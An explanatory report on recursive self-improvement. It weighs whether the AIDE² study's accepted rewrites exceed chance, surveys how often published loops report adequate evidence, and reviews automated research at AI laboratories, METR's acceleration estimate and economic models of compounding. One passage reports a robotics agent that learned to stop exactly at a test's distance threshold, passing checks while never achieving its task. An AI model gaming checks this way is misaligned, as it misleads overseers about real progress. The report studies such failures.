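A ceiling on scores could also hide a real difference. Both arms finished close to the 0.778 that the main run had reached. If no scaffold can do much better on these tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, a good improver and a mediocre one would end with similar scores. Speed would then be a better measure, and the evolved agent seemed to be faster. But this evidence comes from the same six runs, and the researchers don't claim that the difference in speed is real.

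The test also held the evolved agent to a demanding standard, because it compared the step-47 agent with the human-built agent rather than with the simplified starting agent it descends from. If the starting agent was a poor improver, matching the human-built agent would mean that the run had produced agents much better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues could have tested how good an improver the starting agent was by adding a third arm in which it did the rewriting. But a self-sustaining loop needs an agent that is a better improver than the human-built one, because replacing the improver with an equally good one wouldn't speed up progress.

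### How many acceptances would luck produce?

Chen and colleagues use the term "null loop" for a loop whose proposals make no real difference. Such a loop still accepts an average of 4.2 out of 99 proposals by luck. The three AIDE² runs accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. Neither paper makes this comparison, which is based on their published figures. The same figures imply that about one null run in nine would accept seven or more proposals, so the chance that at least one of three null runs would do so is about 30%. The number of acceptances is therefore no evidence that AIDE² found real improvements.

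The timing of the acceptances is slightly better evidence. In a null loop, records are easy to set early and become much rarer later. On average, about two of the 4.2 acceptances come in the first ten proposals and about two in the remaining 89. The main run accepted two in the first ten and five afterwards. Luck would produce at least five late acceptances only about one time in fifteen. But the main run also had the most acceptances of the three runs, so this is weak evidence.

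The null loop doesn't describe AIDE² exactly:

| Assumption of the null loop | What happened in AIDE² | Likely effect on lucky acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Every proposal gets a score | Proposals that failed to run got no grade | Fewer. If 40 of the 99 had failed, the average would be 3.7 |
| All proposals are equally good | Some scored far below the best agent | Fewer, because a bad proposal needs more luck to set a record |
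| Errors are independent | The agents faced the same tasks, and each was a rewrite of an earlier one | Possibly fewer. If all the errors were identical, there would be none |

Each grade averages results from many tasks and several runs of each, which reduces the apparent gain from lucky acceptances in a null loop. It doesn't reduce the number of lucky acceptances, which is the same whatever the size of the noise. A null loop with 99 proposals and Gaussian noise has an average apparent gain of about 2.5 standard deviations, so luck would typically account for the full rise of 0.075 only if grades had a standard deviation of about 0.03. Srikanth and colleagues don't report their standard deviation, so it's unclear from the grades how much of the rise was real.

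Lucky grades during selection can't explain AIDE²'s gains on outside benchmarks, at least in the main run, because those benchmarks had no influence on which agents the system kept. In a null loop, where proposals have no real effect, the final agent's expected gain on an independent test is zero, however many proposals the loop has accepted. But the final AIDE² agent beat the starting agent by 254 points on ALE-Bench, more than seven times the standard error of the difference. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the gains were about three and a half times their standard errors.

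The main run therefore produced a better research agent. But the researchers tested only agents from that run on the outside benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the other two runs also produced real improvements.

Luck also affects other loops. Chen and colleagues cite Athanor, which automates research on the later stages of model training. Its developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates, and 19 averaged below their first score in the later evaluations.

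### What published studies report

Chen and colleagues also counted how often researchers provide the evidence their claims need. In October 2026 they searched a preprint server for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, and found 114 that ran an improvement loop and evaluated the result. In 90 of these, including the AIDE² paper, the researchers described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

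| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks that guided the loop | 81 of 90 |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in any selection | 54 of 90 |
| Comparison with a simpler method on the same budget | 33 of 90 |
| Independent evaluation of two or more full runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A control that removes or randomises the feedback | 17 of 90 |
| A swap test on a matched budget, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 |

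Most of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver reported a related comparison, and it nearly always favoured their own system. But the comparison usually didn't test whether the improver had become better. Seven studies compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed, and nine made some other comparison, such as with a different method. Three ran both improvers from the same starting system but didn't state that the budgets matched, and another three reported no comparison.

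In one of the four true swap tests, MetaRSI's original improver added 4.9 points and its updated improver added 7.2. AIDE² is not among the 26, because Srikanth and colleagues ran the test but did not claim a better improver.

Passing a loop's own checks can be very weak evidence of improvement. In a robotics study in the census, an agent went through 123 rounds of learning new skills, and the system kept only the skills that passed several tests, but the robot never succeeded at its target task. One test checked whether the robot had come within a certain distance of an object, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance.

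The census figures are approximate. An AI assistant proposed the original classifications, and a person independently classified a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174 of them. Nobody checked most of the other classifications individually. Among the self-described studies in the corrected sample, 45% evaluated on tasks that weren't used for selection, compared with 60% in the full census, and 14% independently evaluated two or more full runs. The real figures may therefore be lower than those in the table.

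The count of swap tests is more reliable, because a person independently classified every comparison of improvers that Chen and colleagues had identified. But with only 26 studies, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 34%. Some of the decisions are also debatable. Chen and colleagues don't count the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* as a swap test because they say the task agent moved with the improver, but that experiment also included a version in which only the improver moved.

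The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and its results include only the experiments researchers reported. As a check, Chen and colleagues examined 20 well-known papers on self-improving systems, 18 of which were outside the search results. Eight of the 20 claimed a better improver, and only STOP compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point.

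## AI research automated inside the laboratories

AIDE² improved the code around its language models but left the models unchanged. AI laboratories can improve the models too, because they train them. Their staff use each new model to help build the next one, which is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense.

### The loop in 2026

At a leading laboratory such as Anthropic, the loop goes roughly as follows:

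1. People decide which abilities to aim for and which ideas deserve computing time.
2. Models write most of the code, and help to run experiments and prepare training data.
3. The laboratory tests the results on benchmarks and adds the changes that help to its recipe for the next model.
4. Gradient descent trains the next model from that recipe.
5. Staff start using the new model for research, often before the public can.

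Much of the AI research automated inside laboratories is hill-climbing. A team that tries twenty mixtures of training data and keeps the one with the lowest error doesn't need to know why it worked best. Nor does a team need to know why a change makes training code faster, because run time is easy to measure. Models suit this kind of work because they can run many trials without anyone watching.

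Other parts of the loop require understanding. Laboratories can't afford to test every idea on a full-size model, so they test on small models and judge which results will carry over. For example, a small model that trains briefly may do best on a narrow set of very clean text, but a large model that trains for much longer would run out of new text in that set. Someone who understands this would not choose that set for the large model, despite the result of the small experiment. People also have to decide what the benchmarks should measure and work out why a training run has gone wrong.

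The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes people as still in control at Anthropic and models as mainly research assistants. Outside reviewers concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

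### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, provided the first documented link from a language model back to its own training. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system in which a language model changes some of the better programs in a population to make new candidates. An evaluator, which the user normally provides, then scores them.

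*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person starts AlphaEvolve by writing instructions, a first program and the evaluator. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores each new program and returns only the best correct ones to the population. To avoid settling on one design too early, it can keep several populations separate, or keep the best program of each length and level of complexity.

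*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among its uses. The original paper by Alexander Novikov and colleagues gives the savings for Google:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Measured result |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources |
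| A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini, Google's main language model | Ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |

AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, but only slightly. It made one training routine 23% faster, which cut that routine's running time by about 19%. Total training time fell by 1%, which implies that the routine took up only about 5% of training. If each new Gemini enabled AlphaEvolve to save another 1%, training would take about 10% less time after ten generations. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each cycle of this feedback loop took months. They did not measure whether the faster training led to a better AlphaEvolve.

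AlphaEvolve searches by hill-climbing, although its language model draws on extensive programming knowledge to propose changes. People supply the understanding when they set up the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of specialists who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing what AlphaEvolve did with their first attempt. The experimenters who evolved simulated creatures had the same difficulty.

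### The laboratories' own figures

*When AI builds itself*, published by the Anthropic Institute in June 2026, gives several measures of how much Anthropic relies on Claude. Anthropic added an "R&D Automation Index" in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern".

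| Measure | What it means | Reported result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | Share of the code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Anthropic |
| Code per engineer | Average code shipped per quarter, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times as much | Anthropic |
| R&D Automation Index | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
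| Research intern | A system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | Reached by September 2026 | OpenAI |

None of these figures shows how fast the models are improving. Claude could write 80% of the code while people made all the important decisions, and engineers might ship more code because Claude writes longer programs. *When AI builds itself* says of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet".

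Anthropic also tests how much Claude can speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, give average speed-ups of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 16.5 times for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. These gains are much larger than AlphaEvolve's 1%, mainly because the test starts from slow code, whereas engineers had already spent years optimising Google's code. The results are evidence that Claude is getting better at this kind of programming, but not that Anthropic can train its real models 16 times as fast.

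The Automation Index is more relevant because it covers research as well as code. But it relies on Claude models to estimate how much of the work Claude led, and they may all tend to overestimate it. The commentator Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites this as consistent with other forecasts. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter of the work was. Since laboratories probably automate the easiest work first, the last few per cent could take much longer.

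OpenAI's intern also needs a lot of help. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though scores on other tests had risen. If he is right, models can improve quickly at well-defined work without making much difference to the research that would improve them further.

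### From more code to faster research

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much a researcher's total output would increase if they produced eight times as much code. Assuming that each line was as useful as before, he found that coding agents more than doubled output in every standard economic model he tried. In one common type of model, output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything else, so eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the output even if nothing else changes. The assumption that each line is as useful as before is the weak point of the estimate, and Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

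A different calculation gives a lower speedup. Suppose coding takes up half of a project and AI makes it 8 times as fast. The project then takes 56% as long, which makes it 1.8 times as fast. However fast the coding becomes, the project can't run more than twice as fast unless AI speeds up the other half too. In Kwa's approach, researchers change how they work when code becomes quick to write. They may test five versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to build, and so make more progress with the same amount of thinking.

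Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a later trial (METR, 2026), developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. The true gain could also be much larger, because the trial lost many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR concluded that AI had probably made developers faster by late 2025, but could not say by how much.

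Self-reported gains are larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work around March 2026. The median respondents said AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, according to METR's *Featured Research*, which warns that the true gain may be smaller.

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain when Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI assistance was as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay describes this as very unlikely.

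By October, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These estimates came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

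### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside group could do better by measuring how fast the models are improving and then estimating how much of the change came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, did this with internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

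Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and figures on staff use of AI. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI developed. The index puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale, so researchers can compare models that were tested on different ones. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

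That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

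Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The internal data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026 and made the change much harder to explain as one jump.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People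 developed that method, so part of the recent acceleration may be due to a single human idea.

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose answers a computer or person can easily check, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer work. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look better by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model changes real work.

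#### Access and redactions

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. McCandlish said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his.

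METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the missing details could help other developers go faster, and McCandlish accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder for others to check. Under the agreement, METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

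Outsiders can therefore partly examine the benchmark trend, but they mostly have to trust METR about its causes. METR acknowledges this and says that its own staff and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. Members of the METR team disagreed with one another, although most came to think that the pace had roughly doubled. They had not expected a large acceleration when they began, so they were probably not looking for one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

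METR (2026) had already concluded in a May review that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

### Whether the findings conflict

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's estimate two months later seems to contradict this, but the numbers behind the two statements are close together. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August, and Mowshowitz gives the estimates from two later system cards:

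| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| The same report, private version | Just below 2, though possibly above it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

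METR's interval includes all these numbers. Its estimate is higher than the Haiku card's mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, one of which finished training only in September or October. Anthropic was also asking whether the higher speed had lasted, which is hard to establish with about a year of data.

METR and Anthropic disagree more sharply about how Anthropic described its evidence. METR calculated from figures in the private August report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. But Anthropic had said in the private report that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

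The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 matters less for forecasting than for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis, including its status under the policy. The available data can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2.

Neither finding settles whether each improvement in the loop speeds up the next. METR compared the average speed in two periods, so a single lasting increase would produce the same result as an ongoing acceleration. A swap test would be more informative, such as giving the same research projects to a team using an older model and a team using a newer one.

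### When automated research would compound

Economists often describe research with an equation like this:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A measures how much a laboratory's software can achieve with a given amount of computing power, and R is the amount of research effort. λ is the return to effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort stays constant, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 29% if β is 0.5, and by half if β is 1.

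While people do the research, a laboratory has to keep hiring to offset the increasing difficulty. If AI does all of it on a fixed amount of computing power, better software provides more or better AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The equation then becomes:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the equation from the seed AI debate, dI/dt = c · I^k, with k equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). In these examples λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year:

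| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling | × 1.07 | × 1 | × 0.76 |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 9 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 10 years | 47 years |

A modest change in β determines whether gains compound or fade, but compounding can still be slow. With β at 0.5, ten doublings take only a quarter less time than they would at a steady pace.

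A laboratory could also have a very fast burst of progress from a loop that is already slowing down. Suppose automation suddenly gives it ten times as much research effort. With λ at 0.6, progress starts about four times as fast, so the first doubling takes three months instead of twelve. If β is 1, each later doubling takes longer than the last, but the first five still take only about 28 months in total, compared with five years at the old steady pace.

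METR's result is weak evidence about the values of λ and β because Anthropic is still handing research tasks to AI, which would raise its research effort for a while whichever of the two is greater. Its computing power also keeps growing, and people still do much of the work. The pace of progress would clearly show whether each gain was large enough to produce the next only after AI had taken over most of the research.

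### Labour and experiments

The equation assumes that better AI researchers are enough to increase research effort. But AI research also needs experiments, which use computing power, and a thousand AI researchers may have little to do while they wait for the same few machines. The AI researchers use computing power too, so a laboratory with a fixed amount has to divide it between running them and running their experiments.

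How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the "elasticity of substitution". If it is below 1, labour and experiments are complements, like cooks and ovens, and adding only one of them soon stops helping. If it is above 1, they are substitutes. The table shows how research effort would rise if labour increased and compute for experiments stayed the same, with both equally important at the start:

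| Amount of labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The columns are nearly the same when labour doubles, so early results from automation provide little evidence about which one is right. They are very different once labour has increased a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, twelve times as much labour would raise research effort by 1.85 times. This is close to what METR found at Anthropic, where staff reported twelvefold gains and progress roughly doubled. But exaggerated self-reports would explain the gap between reported gains and progress just as well.

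In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, using data on spending on both at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their results depended on what they counted as an experiment. Labour and compute were substitutes in their basic model, but complements in a second version that assumed useful experiments have to grow with the size of the largest models.

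The main dispute is whether small experiments show well enough what will work in large models. If they do, a laboratory with fixed computing power can run more of them every year as better software reduces the computing power each one needs. Skilled AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and catch bugs before wasting a long run. But if a method that works in a small model often fails in a large one, the laboratory has to test it near full size. It has enough computing power for only a few such tests, however many AI researchers it has, and the tests need more computing power with each new generation of models.

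METR looked for bottlenecks of this kind at Anthropic and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived, so it isn't confident in it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. A year without a bottleneck would also fit every column in the table, since the limits appear only after labour has grown a great deal.

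Cunningham and eight co-authors (2026) present a series of simple models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They divide the loop into separate effects, such as how much better algorithms improve a model and how much a better model speeds up work on algorithms, and combine these into an overall strength of feedback. Two of the economists explain in a METR note that the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain of these.

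The note lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out. Laboratories might run short of data, or of compute for training, experiments or running the AI researchers themselves. Models might also become better at designing algorithms, or at research and development more broadly, without improving much at anything else. The economists don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming. They conclude that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but they don't predict one. They call their estimates of the model's parameters very loose, and the paper lists further data they would like laboratories to publish.
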